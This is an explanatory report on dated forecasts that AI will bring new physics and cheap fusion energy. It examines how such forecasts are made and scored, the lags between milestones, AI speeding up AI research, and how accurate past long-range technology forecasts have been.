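# Forecasting when AI will bring new physics and cheap energy, and why dated predictions of technological change often fail

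## What a dated forecast of new physics or cheap energy claims

A dated forecast is a claim that a stated event will happen in or by a stated year. Since 2024, the heads of several artificial intelligence (AI) companies have made dated forecasts, or remarks that newspapers treated as forecasts, about new fundamental physics and cheap energy. New fundamental physics here means that AI systems would find laws of nature that physicists have missed. The cheap energy would often come from nuclear fusion, the process that powers the Sun. The dates range from 2026 to about 2041. They are hard to compare, mostly because the speakers attach them to different events, so the exact wording of each forecast matters.

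### The claims and the people who made them

Sam Altman is chief executive of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. Altman (2024), in *The Intelligence Age*, an essay dated 23 September 2024, wrote of near-magical abilities arriving "in the next couple of decades". The essay lists "the discovery of all of physics" among the triumphs that will "eventually become commonplace", next to a repaired climate and a space colony, and it promises "abundant energy" as well. (How the discovery of all of physics could become commonplace is a puzzle, since it can only happen once.)

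In the essay, Altman gives a rough date only for superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability. For physics, he writes only "eventually". He thought superintelligence might be "a few thousand days" away, and added that it might take longer. Morris (2024), in *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence could be just ‘a few thousand days’*, calculates that 2,000 days is 5.5 years and 5,000 days is just under 14. Counted from the essay, that range runs from early 2030 to the middle of 2038.

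In February 2026, Altman told a summit in India that "early versions of true superintelligence" might be only a couple of years away, according to Hindustan Times' *Couple of years away from superintelligence*. That points to about 2028, apparently sooner than his earlier date for superintelligence. But early versions can arrive well before superintelligence itself, so we can't tell from the two statements how much his expectations changed.

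His other remarks vary in how much they commit him to. In September 2025, he suggested in a conversation with the physicist David Deutsch that language models might solve quantum gravity in a few years, according to SlashGear's *OpenAI CEO Questions Whether This Is The Ultimate Test For True AGI*. Quantum gravity is the missing theory that would join Einstein's account of gravity to quantum mechanics, so he at least named a specific problem. At an OpenAI event in April 2026, the talk was of making "a decade's worth of scientific progress in a year" and finding materials for cheap, safe energy. That passage can't turn out false, because all of it is conditional and it gives no date (OpenAI, *Event Replay*, 2026).

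Later that month Patrick Collison, who runs the payments company Stripe, asked Altman when the world would have its first profitable fusion reactor. According to the summary that accompanies *Sam Altman in conversation with Patrick Collison* (2026), Altman answered that it would be within five years, so by the spring of 2031.

Altman has an interest in both promises. Forbes India's *Sam Altman* reports that he holds no direct equity in OpenAI, estimates his other investments at $3 billion, and describes the company as reportedly seeking another $100 billion from investors. His link to fusion is closer. A Fortune headline calls Helion Energy "Sam Altman's fusion startup" and mentions 2028 as a possible year for it to first supply power to the grid.

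Elon Musk made the most testable of the physics claims on 9 July 2025, at the launch of Grok 4, a chatbot model from his company xAI. According to the full remark in Israel Hayom's *Musk makes audacious claim on Grok; crowd silent*, Grok "might discover new physics next year", meaning 2026, and would "almost certainly" have done so within two years. Musk named a system, a loosely defined event, two dates and something close to a probability, but he did not explain how a chatbot would make such a discovery. Scientific American's *New Grok 4 Takes on ‘Humanity’s Last Exam’* reported only the weaker claim, possible new physics by the end of 2026, and left out that Musk called it nearly certain by mid-2027.

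The claim with the longest horizon comes from Demis Hassabis, who runs Google's AI laboratory, DeepMind, and won a Nobel Prize in 2024 for AlphaFold, a system that predicts the shapes of proteins. Fortune's *How Demis Hassabis is leading Google through an innovator’s dilemma* (2026) transcribes an interview at the World Economic Forum in Davos, where the interviewer asked for his "biggest, boldest prediction". He replied that, "done right", "a new golden era of discovery" would come in 10 to 15 years, and immediately added, "That's what I hope". On energy, he said AI would "maybe help with fusion, or solar, or optimal batteries". He placed radical abundance and travel to the stars after that, but gave no dates for them.

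Lichtenberg (2026), in *Google’s Nobel-winning AI leader sees a ‘renaissance’ ahead*, wrote up the same interview for the same magazine on the same day. He left out both the condition "done right" and the hope, and wrote that Hassabis "predicted" the golden era. (Fortune edited the transcript lightly, but an editor is unlikely to have added the hedges.) Lichtenberg also wrote, in his own voice, of a world in which AI has "successfully bottled the scientific method". *The Physics Department That Slowed Down*, an essay on a personal blog, then presents that phrase as part of Hassabis's vision, though it doesn't appear in his answer.

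A forecaster's commercial stake is a reason to check the forecast carefully, but it doesn't make the forecast wrong. Some academics also predict short timelines. Physics World reports that Matthew Schwartz, a theoretical physicist at Harvard, predicted in a talk that large language models will surpass human intelligence in five years.

### What a forecast needs before anyone can score it

A forecast can be scored only if two people who disagree about the future can agree, once the date has passed, on whether the event happened. The rule they set in advance for deciding this is called the resolution criterion, and none of the claims above has one. "New physics" might mean a new particle, a new equation for known particles, or a theory that experiments have confirmed. A "golden era of discovery" is even harder to judge, because historians disagree about the boundaries of eras even when they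 have the full historical record.

A forecaster who spreads probability over the years can report a median date, the year by which they think the event is as likely as not to have happened. They can also report an 80% interval, a span of years that they give an 80% chance of containing the event. Usually 10% of the probability falls before the interval and 10% after it, and the later 10% includes the chance that the event never happens. Hassabis's 10 to 15 years looks like an interval, but he attached no probability to it, so it could be anything from a rough guess at the most likely years to a range he is very confident in.

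Probabilities also allow readers to check a forecaster's calibration, which is how closely the stated probabilities match how often the events happen. If a well-calibrated forecaster gives each of many events an 80% chance, about four in five will happen. Checking calibration takes dozens of forecasts. A single hit or miss is very little evidence, which is a problem when forecasting an event that can happen only once.

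Musk's claim needs the least repair. Here is one version that a referee could work with:

> By 9 July 2027, two independent experimental groups will have published five-sigma evidence in peer-reviewed journals for a physical effect that a version of Grok predicted before any human did, and that neither the Standard Model nor general relativity can explain. The probability of this is 40% by 31 December 2026 and 95% by 9 July 2027.

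The Standard Model is the accepted theory of particles and of every force except gravity, and general relativity is Einstein's theory of gravity. Particle physicists usually require five sigma to claim a discovery, which means chance alone would produce a signal that strong about once in 3.5 million tries. A probability of 95% seems a fair reading of "almost certainly". The 40% for "might" is a guess, since people use that word for anything from a small chance to an even one.

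These two numbers imply a fairly specific forecast. If the probability rises in a straight line from zero on launch day to 40%, and then in another straight line to 95%, the median date falls in early February 2027 and the 80% interval runs from late November 2025 to late June 2027. So the offhand remark gives an 80% chance of a revolution in physics within a particular window of about 19 months, which is a much stranger claim than "it might discover new physics next year".

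It is now possible to attach a penalty for error. The Brier score, a common choice, is

$$(p - o)^2$$

where *p* is the stated probability and *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better. A forecast of 95% scores 0.0025 if the event happens and 0.9025 if it doesn't, while someone who shrugs and says 50% gets 0.25 either way. Confidence pays a little when it is right and costs a great deal when it is wrong.

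The 95% looks far less bold if the referee asks only for a new result in theoretical physics, good enough for a journal, that Grok derived and no human had found. OpenAI's model GPT-5.2 produced roughly that kind of result in February 2026. It concerned the scattering of gluons (the particles that carry the strong nuclear force), and a physicist quoted in *The Physics Department That Slowed Down* called it "journal-level research". It wouldn't help Musk, whose claim was about Grok, but it shows how far apart the two readings are. People who argue over whether his prediction was absurd may have different criteria in mind.

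### Input and output milestones

Altman keeps a rod of depleted uranium at OpenAI's office. He described it to Forbes India as an example of a discovery in physics that unlocked "basically unlimited energy", and said that an atomic bomb followed a couple of decades after people first theorised that one was possible. *The Physics Department That Slowed Down* puts the interval at seven years, from the discovery of nuclear fission in December 1938 to Hiroshima in August 1945. Both counts are defensible because they start at different events, but both end with a bomb, so neither measures how long it took to produce usable electricity.

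The way out is to separate two kinds of event. An input milestone is a step that makes a change possible, such as funding, computing power, a solved calculation or a working prototype. An output milestone is the change in the world that the forecast is about, such as a theory confirmed by experiment or a lower price paid for electricity. The time between one milestone and the next is the lag. Fission, the splitting of heavy atomic nuclei, makes a good example because the dates are on record:

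| Date | Event | What people could do from then on |
|---|---|---|
| December 1938 | Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann split uranium nuclei in Berlin | Study fission in a laboratory |
| December 1942 | Enrico Fermi's team in Chicago runs a reactor with a self-sustaining chain reaction | Release nuclear energy steadily and under control |
| December 1951 | EBR-I, an experimental reactor in Idaho, lights four bulbs | Make electricity from fission |
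| June 1954 | A plant at Obninsk, near Moscow, sends about 5 megawatts to the grid | Supply customers, on a tiny scale |
| 1956 | Calder Hall in England starts to feed the national grid | Supply customers on an industrial scale |

Fission power has several correct arrival dates, depending on which event counts as arrival. An engineer might say 1942 or 1951, and a grid operator 1954 or 1956. An economist who wanted fission to provide more than a sliver of the world's electricity would have to say the 1970s. Someone who predicted in 1939 that fission power would arrive by 1952 could claim success because it had lit four light bulbs, while a critic could call the same prediction a failure because no customer had bought any of the electricity. The lags between events were also uneven, and nobody could have inferred the second from the first. The chain reaction came four years after the discovery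 of fission, the first electricity nine years after that, and the first grid supply only two and a half years later.

One input milestone in fusion is especially easy to mistake for an output. Fusion releases energy by joining light nuclei, typically two heavy forms of hydrogen. Fusion gain, written *Q*, is the fusion energy released divided by the energy delivered to the fuel. When *Q* rises above 1, the fuel gives off more energy than it received, which tends to make headlines. But the machinery that heats the fuel wastes energy, as does the turbine that turns heat into electricity, so a plant can pass this milestone without producing more electricity than it uses.

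Take a plant that delivers 50 megawatts to the fuel and reaches a *Q* of 2. The fuel releases 100 megawatts, so 150 megawatts of heat are available in all. If the turbine converts 40% of that, the plant makes 60 megawatts of electricity. If the heating machinery is also 40% efficient, it draws 125. The plant consumes more than twice what it makes, at a gain of 2. With those efficiencies it would break even only at

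$$Q = \frac{1}{0.4 \times 0.4} - 1 = 5.25$$

and in practice somewhat higher, since pumps, magnets and cooling need power as well. Net electricity means that more electricity leaves the plant than the whole plant consumes, and it is a separate milestone from *Q* above 1. Profit is a further one again.

Altman has most often given dates for superintelligence, which is an input to new physics, and how much new physics it would bring is an open question. *The Physics Department That Slowed Down* quotes Dario Amodei, who heads the rival company Anthropic, as writing that particle physicists are "limited by data from particle accelerators" and that it isn't clear they would do drastically better if they were superintelligent. Turning a date for superintelligence into a date for new physics requires an estimate of the lag between them, which Altman gives in his essay only as "eventually".

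His fusion forecast is much more specific. It predicts a profitable reactor, which is a demanding test because the reactor must produce more electricity than it uses and earn more than it costs. That would be the result a fusion investor wants, but it is only a step toward cheap energy. One reactor can make money by selling to a single customer at a high price, and household bills could stay the same for years afterwards.

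## How forecasters arrive at a date

Altman gave no calculation for his "few thousand days". Forecasters who explain their methods mostly extend a trend, survey experts, count the years that have passed without success, multiply the probabilities of the necessary steps, or build a model in which AI speeds up its own development. The choice of method can change the date by decades, so anyone comparing two forecasts needs to know how each was made.

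### Extending a trend

To extrapolate a trend, a forecaster picks a quantity with a long record, fits a curve to it, decides what value would count as the event, and reads off the year in which the curve reaches that value. *AI Futures Model* (2025), from the AI Futures Project, a small group that publishes forecasts of AI progress, applies this method to revenue. It reports that revenue at the frontier of AI was about $20 billion a year and growing 4.1-fold annually. Six more years of that growth would bring it to $100 trillion around the end of 2031. That is most of what the world economy produces in a year today, so either something extraordinary happens by then or growth slows first. The group gives the method some weight, but notes that revenue trends often change and that it is unclear how much revenue would indicate artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people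 across most kinds of mental work.

For costs, forecasters usually plot the trend against production instead of time. The experience curve is the regularity by which unit cost falls by a roughly fixed percentage with each doubling of cumulative production, which is everything that manufacturers have ever made. As a formula:

$$c = c_0\left(\frac{x}{x_0}\right)^{-b}$$

Here *c*₀ is the unit cost when cumulative production was *x*₀, *c* is the cost when it reaches *x*, and *b* sets the steepness. Each doubling multiplies the cost by 2^(−*b*), so a 20% fall per doubling means a *b* of about 0.32. The number of doublings *d* needed for a tenfold cost reduction then follows:

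$$0.8^d = 0.1, \qquad d = \frac{\ln 0.1}{\ln 0.8} \approx 10.3$$

If a technology's cost falls 20% with each doubling of cumulative production, a tenfold fall takes about 10.3 doublings, which means nearly 1,300 times the starting cumulative production. This formula contains no years, so the forecaster must also predict how fast production will grow. If cumulative production doubles every two years, the tenfold fall takes 21 years, and if it doubles every five years, it takes 52. The number of doublings needed also depends heavily on the learning rate. At 15% per doubling, the same fall takes 14.2 doublings, and at 25% it takes 8.

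Solar panels are the best-known case where costs followed such a curve. For fusion power plants, the curve has no starting point because nobody has built a commercial plant, so there is no first-plant cost *c*₀ and no cumulative production to double.

The main weakness of any trend is that forecasters choose quantities they can measure, which may not be the ones they care about. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* gives the example of language models, which by 2018 were beating human scores on a reading-comprehension test but were still useless for most tasks. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, tried to avoid this problem by measuring how many hours a skilled person would need to do the tasks a model can complete. This put easy and hard tests on one scale and produced a widely used trend line.

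But most of METR's tasks are tidy ones that a program can mark. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Naam compared the extrapolated line with data on how staff at OpenAI and Google use AI in their own research. At OpenAI, the length of real tasks that AI completes 80% of the time grew far more slowly from June to October 2026 than the extrapolations implied. Naam had little or no data from Anthropic, which had not released comparable detail.

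### Asking experts

Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee (2019), in *Forecasting Transformative AI*, trace surveys of this kind back to 1972, when Donald Michie polled people at a lecture series in London. Most of them thought human-level machine intelligence would take 50 years or more. (The 50 years ran out in 2022, so anyone who chose "or more" is still in with a chance.)

Modern surveys collect probabilities. AI Impacts, a research group that has repeatedly surveyed AI researchers, asks the question in two ways. Some participants get a list of years and give the probability that the event will happen by each one, while others get a list of probabilities and give a year for each. An analyst then fits a curve to each person's answers and combines the curves into one.

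Gruetzemacher and his co-authors collected 164 complete survey responses at three AI conferences in 2018. The median respondent gave a 50% chance that, within 25 years, AI could automate 90% of the tasks people are paid to do. Raising the threshold to 99% of tasks doubled the median forecast to 50 years.

Researchers at the RAND Corporation, an American think tank, developed the Delphi method during the Cold War. A moderator questions each panel member separately and anonymously, shows everyone the spread of answers and the reasons for them, and asks again. Suppose five panellists date the first commercial fusion plant to 2032, 2035, 2045, 2060 and 2090, which makes the median 2045. The panellist who said 2090 explains that tritium, a fusion fuel, is scarce, which the others hadn't considered. In the next round they say 2038, 2045, 2055, 2065 and 2090, and the median moves to 2055. Anonymity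 keeps the most senior person from dominating, but panellists may still drift toward the middle because they dislike being outliers, and the narrower spread then makes the forecast look better informed than it is.

The wording of the question causes more trouble than any of this. Gruetzemacher and colleagues describe a 2016 survey in which machine-learning researchers gave a median of 45 years for "high-level machine intelligence" and 120 years for AI that outperforms humans at all jobs, although the survey's designers meant the two questions to be logically equivalent. The gap remained in the 2023 AI Impacts survey, where respondents gave a 50% chance that unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047, and that every occupation could be fully automated by 2116. The second date is 69 years after the first, though it should be no later, because occupations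 consist of tasks.

With answers like these, a single median year is close to meaningless. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* instead recommends giving two points on the combined distribution, a 20% chance by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103. That range covers only the middle 60% of the probability.

The forecast also depends on which experts are asked. In the 2018 survey, people at a conference devoted to human-level AI gave earlier dates, with less uncertainty, than people at two general AI conferences. This is unsurprising because people who think human-level AI is a century away are unlikely to attend a conference about it.

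### Counting the years without success

Some forecasts use almost no information. The rule of succession, which the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace worked out in the eighteenth century, requires only the number of years people have tried and failed.

Assume that the event has some fixed chance of happening each year, and that before the first attempt every value of that chance from 0 to 1 is equally likely. After *n* years of failure, the probability of failing again next year is (*n*+1)/(*n*+2). For the year after that it is (*n*+2)/(*n*+3), and so on. When a forecaster multiplies *m* of these fractions together, nearly everything cancels and (*n*+1)/(*n*+*m*+1) remains. The chance of at least one success within *m* years is therefore

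$$P = 1 - \frac{n+1}{n+m+1} = \frac{m}{n+m+1}$$

Physicists began organised work on controlled fusion around 1951, and no plant has yet produced net electricity, so *n* is about 75. The chance of success within the next 25 years is 25/101, or about 25%. The median wait is 76 years, which gives a median date of about 2102. The 80% interval runs from 8 to 684 years. For the five years in which Altman expects a profitable reactor, the rule gives a 5/81 chance, or about 6%, of producing net electricity, whether or not the reactor is profitable.

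A physicist who has followed every fusion experiment since 1951 would get the same answer from this formula as someone who knows only the year 1951. This makes the formula useful as a check on enthusiasm, but it ignores all the evidence about whether the problem is nearly solved. Its starting assumption is also very odd, because at the launch of a project, when *n* is 0, it gives a 50% chance of success in the first year and 91% within ten.

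Tom Davidson, in a 2021 report for the foundation Open Philanthropy, replaced that assumption with what he called semi-informative priors. The forecaster chooses the probability of success in the first year, *f*, by looking at a reference class, a set of past cases comparable to the new one, such as other ambitious research goals. The formula becomes

$$P = \frac{m}{n+m+\frac{1}{f}-1}$$

and setting *f* to 1/2 gives Laplace's version back. With *f* at 1/300, a value Davidson considered reasonable for AGI, the same 75 years of failure and 25 years of waiting yield 6% instead of 25%, and the median wait grows to 374 years. Davidson also tried counting research effort or computing power in place of calendar years, so that a decade of heavy investment counts as many more attempts than a quiet one. His central estimate for AGI by 2036 was 8%. The method is far more sensible than Laplace's at the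 start of a project, but the answer now depends heavily on *f*, and people can argue about the right reference class indefinitely.

### Multiplying the steps

If an event requires ten steps and each has an 80% chance, the chance of all ten is 0.8¹⁰, or 11%. At 90% each, it is 35%, so two forecasters who differ by ten percentage points on each step will differ threefold on the result.

The best-known use of this method on AI is by Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023), in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, an entry in a contest run by Open Philanthropy. They define transformative AGI as AI that can do nearly all valuable work at human cost or less. Each probability in their list assumes that the earlier steps have succeeded:

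| Step, by 2043 | Probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| Someone invents the algorithms | 60% | 60% |
| AI learns faster than humans do | 40% | 24% |
| Running costs fall below $25 per hour of human-equivalent work | 16% | 3.8% |
| Companies build cheap, capable robots at scale | 60% | 2.3% |
| Production of chips and electricity grows massively | 46% | 1.1% |
| Regulation does not derail progress | 70% | 0.7% |
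| AI itself does not cause a delay | 90% | 0.7% |
| No war derails it | 70% | 0.5% |
| No pandemic derails it | 90% | 0.4% |
| No severe depression derails it | 95% | 0.4% |

The contest's judges had put the chance between about 10% and 45%. For ten steps to give even a 10% chance, their probabilities would need to average 79%.

Critics of such calculations usually object that the steps are correlated. Suppose AI development is equally likely to be easy, in which case each of ten steps has a 98% chance, or hard, in which case each has a 62% chance. Each step then has an 80% chance overall, and someone who judged the steps separately and multiplied would get an 11% chance of all ten. The actual chance is 41%, because all ten steps are likely to happen if development is easy.

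Allyn-Feuer and Sanders anticipate this objection. Each of their probabilities is conditional on the earlier steps succeeding, so multiplying them is correct. They assume, for instance, that a world on its way to AGI builds chip factories far faster than today's world does and has a higher risk of war. The objection therefore holds only if they misjudged what such worlds would be like, which is easy to do. To estimate the growth in chip production, they had to imagine a world in which the four earlier steps had all succeeded, and their own estimates put the chance of that at 2.3%.

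A list of required steps also leaves out routes that nobody has thought of. If the learning step and the cost step each had one substitute, with an even chance of working when the main route fails, the probability of the learning step would rise from 40% to 70%, that of the cost step from 16% to 58%, and the final estimate from 0.4% to 2.5%. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders reply that they kept the steps generic enough to cover most routes, but they concede that a framework of ten multiplied probabilities is "almost fated to produce low odds".

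The calculation gives the probability of meeting one deadline but doesn't give a median date. A war that delays AGI from 2042 to 2046 counts as a failure, just like a discovery that AGI is impossible. To get a distribution over years, a forecaster would have to re-estimate all ten steps for 2050, 2060 and so on.

### Modelling AI that speeds up AI research

AI models now help build their successors. As AI improves, it speeds up researchers, who then produce better AI sooner. A causal model represents each link in this loop with an equation. The forecaster estimates the strength of the links, runs the model many times with different plausible values, and counts how many runs reach the predicted event by each year.

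Feedback can change a date a great deal. Suppose the remaining research would take 48 months at the old pace. If AI makes research 1.7 times as fast and the speed stays there, it takes 28 months. If the extra 0.7 doubles every five months, the time *T* in months satisfies

$$\int_0^T \left(1 + 0.7 \cdot 2^{t/5}\right)dt = 48$$

and *T* is a little under 15.

*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, AI Futures Project, August 2026) uses a model of this kind to predict when the "automated coder" will arrive. An automated coder is an AI so useful that the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than give up AI for coding. The update also offers a simpler version, essentially a trend extrapolation, which assumes that uplift minus one grows exponentially, where uplift is the factor by which AI speeds up a company's programmers.

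Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, estimated that present uplift is 2, that the part above 1 doubles every five months, and that an automated coder would have an uplift of 20. The part above 1 then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and gives a date of May 2028. If the doubling time is three and a half months, the date is November 2027. If it stays at five months but present uplift is 1.04, which the project reports as roughly his lower bound, the date is spring 2030.

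The group ran the full model in three versions, one anchored to uplift, one to revenue and one to METR's task lengths, and got similar dates. Kokotajlo took this as a reason to be somewhat more confident. He had sensibly guessed the inputs before calculating the results, but agreement between three sets of guesses by the same person is much weaker evidence than agreement between three people working independently.

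Less than three months later, the forecast changed sharply. On 5 November, after eleven weeks with access to Anthropic's internal data, METR reported that the company was improving its models at about twice the earlier rate. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR did not rule out a speed-up of anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI itself accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports a speed-up of 1.9 times on Anthropic's own benchmark index, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

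Outsiders can't check most of this. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* mentions disagreements within METR's team. METR also warned that the index covers tasks that are easy to check, and that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make later progress look faster by comparison.

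In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated from these figures that AI was making progress 1.7 times as fast as it would be without AI. Even in the most aggressive version of their August model, a speed-up that large by November had less than a 4% chance. The researcher Ryan Greenblatt had also expected a smaller speed-up, between 1.15 and 1.3 times, according to Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

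The group updated its forecast by keeping the same model and discarding every run that did not show a speed-up of about 1.7 in November 2026. In the remaining runs, the median date for a "superhuman AI researcher" is February 2027, three months after publication. This milestone is reached when a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than employ the best human researchers without AI. The median date moved later when the group also required the runs to match an estimated speed-up of 1.2 in May.

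When a model gives a probability under 4% to what then happens, its equations may be wrong, and this procedure doesn't correct them, because the surviving runs use the same equations as the discarded ones. Lifland and colleagues looked for the error and came to no strong conclusion. Their forecast doesn't depend on the filtered model alone, since they also ran several simple extrapolations, which gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028. But the extrapolations rely heavily on data from one company. The mid-2028 date comes from employees' reports of their uplift. Anthropic's latest reports of that kind ran as high as twelvefold, and METR considered them very weak evidence.

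### Why the current AI forecasts differ

As of December 2026, prominent forecasts of advanced AI run from next year to the next century:

| Source and time | Event | Condition | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project, April 2026 | Automated coder | Not clearly stated | Kokotajlo's median: mid-2028 |
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | No substantial deliberate slowdown | Likely in 2027 |
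| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | AI that beats top experts at virtually all mental tasks | No substantial deliberate slowdown | 35–65% chance before 2028 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, April–May 2026 | A panel majority agrees that AGI exists | It happens before 2100 | Expert median: 2050 |
| AI Impacts, 2023 | Machines can do every task | Science continues undisrupted | Median: 2047 |
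| AI Impacts, 2023 | Every occupation can be fully automated | Science continues undisrupted | Median: 2116 |

The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for the automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and the median moved slightly earlier again in August. The November dates are for the AI researcher, which would have to write its own code, so the automated coder could hardly arrive later than the researcher.

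*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) is a good example of how readers turn a distribution into a date. It describes a scenario in which AI takes over AI research during 2027. Kokotajlo and colleagues later added a note that 2027 had been their single most likely year and that their medians were somewhat later. A median can easily fall after the most likely year when a distribution has a long tail of late dates.

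Some of the spread in the table arises because the forecasts are about different events. An automated coder only has to do one kind of work well enough for one company. The definition of AGI in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* requires a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. Metaculus, a website where volunteers post forecasts, has separate questions for a "weakly general" AI, which must pass several tests, including playing an old video game, and for a fuller version that must also assemble a model car. Its forecasters have tended to expect the fuller version several years later.

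Forecast dates also depend on conditions that headlines usually omit. The institute's 2050 date is conditional on AGI arriving before 2100, which the median expert gave an 80% chance. The overall chance of AGI by 2050 is therefore about 40%, and an unconditional median would fall in the late 2050s. The AI Futures Project's dates assume that nobody deliberately slows AI development, so a reader who expects governments or companies to slow it should expect later dates.

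Forecasts still disagree widely about the two most similar events. Lifland and his co-authors give a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all mental tasks before 2028. This requires more ability than the institute's event, so it should come later, other things being equal. Yet the institute's experts give their easier version a 25% chance by 2039 if it happens this century, or about 20% overall. Even if the risk of a deliberate slowdown had halved the 20% figure, removing that risk would raise it only to 40% by 2039. The requirements on cost and on agreement by a panel could explain a few more years of the gap, but most of it must come from different beliefs about how fast AI will improve.

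The same holds for Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, who estimate a 0.4% chance by 2043. Removing robots, regulation and AI-caused delay from their list makes their event and condition more like the AI Futures Project's, but raises the estimate to only about 1%.

The difference in belief may be partly due to timing, because the institute's panel answered six months before METR's report. According to Zvi's *Quickly, There's No Time*, Eli Lifland's median date for the superhuman AI researcher was about 2030 before the report and 2027 after it. Zvi also expects fast progress, but he puts the chance of such a researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%.

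The institute also asked when an AI model will complete, with 80% success on METR's test, software tasks that take a human expert eight hours, a question that leaves little room for dispute over definitions. The median expert said 2030 and the median superforecaster (someone with an outstanding record in forecasting tournaments) said 2028. When the survey opened in April, the record was an hour and a half, so the experts' answer implied that it would double about every 20 months. It doubled before the survey closed, when METR added a new model that managed three hours and six minutes. The experts' date for this test was probably too late. Their later dates for AGI could still prove reasonable if Naam is right that such tests overstate what AI can do in real work.

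## How accurate long-range technology forecasts have been

Most current AI forecasts can't be graded for years, but long-range forecasts made between the 1960s and the 1990s can be graded now. Few researchers have tried. *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (Kott and Perconti, 2018) found perhaps two earlier studies of technology forecasts made more than 25 years ahead. Kott and Perconti's own study and two by a consulting firm bring the number of useful studies to five. The share of forecasts judged correct ranges from 14% to 76% across these studies, and much of that spread comes from how the forecasts were graded.

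### Five studies of old forecasts

The most famous set of old forecasts is in *The Year 2000*, a 1967 book by the nuclear strategist Herman Kahn and his colleague Anthony Wiener. They listed 100 technical innovations as "very likely in the last third of the twentieth century". For *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?*, Albright (2002) had eight experts rate each one from 1 ("Bingo") to 5 ("What were they thinking?"). Cheap worldwide communication and business computers were among the best rated. Months-long human hibernation came last, just behind the use of nuclear explosives for mining and generating power.

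Parente and Anderson-Parente (2011) checked a 1981 exercise in which forecasters named nine developments in mental health care that would happen within 30 years and nine that would not. The forecasters got 13 of the 18 right. Random guessing would do that well about 5% of the time, so the result is decent evidence of skill, though from a very small sample. Half of the forecasts also said that something would not happen, which is often easier to get right.

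The consulting firm's first study, by Fye, Charbonneau, Hay and Mullins (2013), covered about 300 technology forecasts. According to Kott and Perconti, it excluded horizons beyond 20 years as outliers, so its low score for long-term forecasts does not cover those horizons. The second study, *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (Mullins, 2018), covered forecasts made ten or more years ahead, on population, the economy and other subjects as well as technology. Her team took 761 usable forecasts from 16 reports and books, and could establish what had happened for 435 of them.

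Kott and Perconti collected 81 statements about what military technology would be like in 2020 from five 1990s sources, including a novel. Ten senior US Army scientists graded the statements, with four to ten of them judging each one.

| Study | Forecasts | Years ahead | What counts as correct | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Albright | 100 innovations | 33 | Average rating of 2 ("Okay") or better | About 45% |
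| Parente and Anderson-Parente | 18 on mental health care | 30 | The development happened, or failed to happen, as predicted | 72% |
| Fye and colleagues | About 300 on technology | Up to 20 | Event within 30% of the forecast's horizon, early or late | 38–39% up to ten years, 14% beyond |
| Mullins | 423 on all subjects, of which 128 on technology | 10 or more | Same 30% rule | 36% overall, 37% for technology |
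| Kott and Perconti | 81 on military technology | About 20–30 | A tested system exists somewhere, with partial credit | 76% |

### What counts as a hit

Accuracy rates depend on how forecasts are graded, so the higher rate for military forecasts doesn't show that military forecasters are twice as good as everyone else. A grader can count a forecast as correct if the event ever happens, if it happens by the stated date, or if it happens within some tolerance of that date, and the same forecast can pass one test and fail another.

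An appendix to Mullins's study lists a forecast about the labour force, made in 1967 for the year 2000. It almost certainly comes from Kahn and Wiener, whose book is her only source from 1967. The event happened in 1968. It therefore happened, and it happened by 2000, with 32 years to spare. But the forecast looked 33 years ahead, and 30% of 33 is about 10, so the tolerance rule accepts only the years from about 1990 to 2010. Mullins scored it as a miss, and one so extreme that she left it out of her statistics. Other arrival dates would have produced other combinations:

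| Year of the event | Did it ever happen? | Did it happen by 2000? | Did it happen within 30%? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1968 (actual) | Hit | Hit | Miss |
| 1995 | Hit | Hit | Hit |
| 2008 | Hit | Miss | Hit |
| 2030 | Hit, eventually | Miss | Miss |

As with fission power, the answer depends on which event the grader dates. Satellite broadcasts direct to homes, one of the best-rated items on Kahn and Wiener's list, began in Japan in 1984 and reached DirecTV's American customers in 1994. Both dates meet a deadline of 2000, but only 1994 falls within the 30% tolerance.

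Kott and Perconti used generous rules. They counted a technology as available if any country had a finished system that had passed its tests, if a company offered one for sale, or if anyone used one experimentally. This is defensible, since armies often don't buy a weapon in quantity until a war makes them need it, but it tests whether something can be built, regardless of its price or how widely it is adopted. They also published two years before the forecasts came due. And because they pooled several authors, their list includes both a forecast that an electromagnetic gun would operate on an aerial gunship and a forecast that no such guns would be available on ground or air platforms. Including contradictory forecasts nearly guarantees a hit and a miss.

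Kott and Perconti also judged that 72 of the 81 statements (89%) met an even looser standard, which was to name a line of research that had advanced and was still being funded. Fusion power would have met this standard in almost any year since the 1950s.

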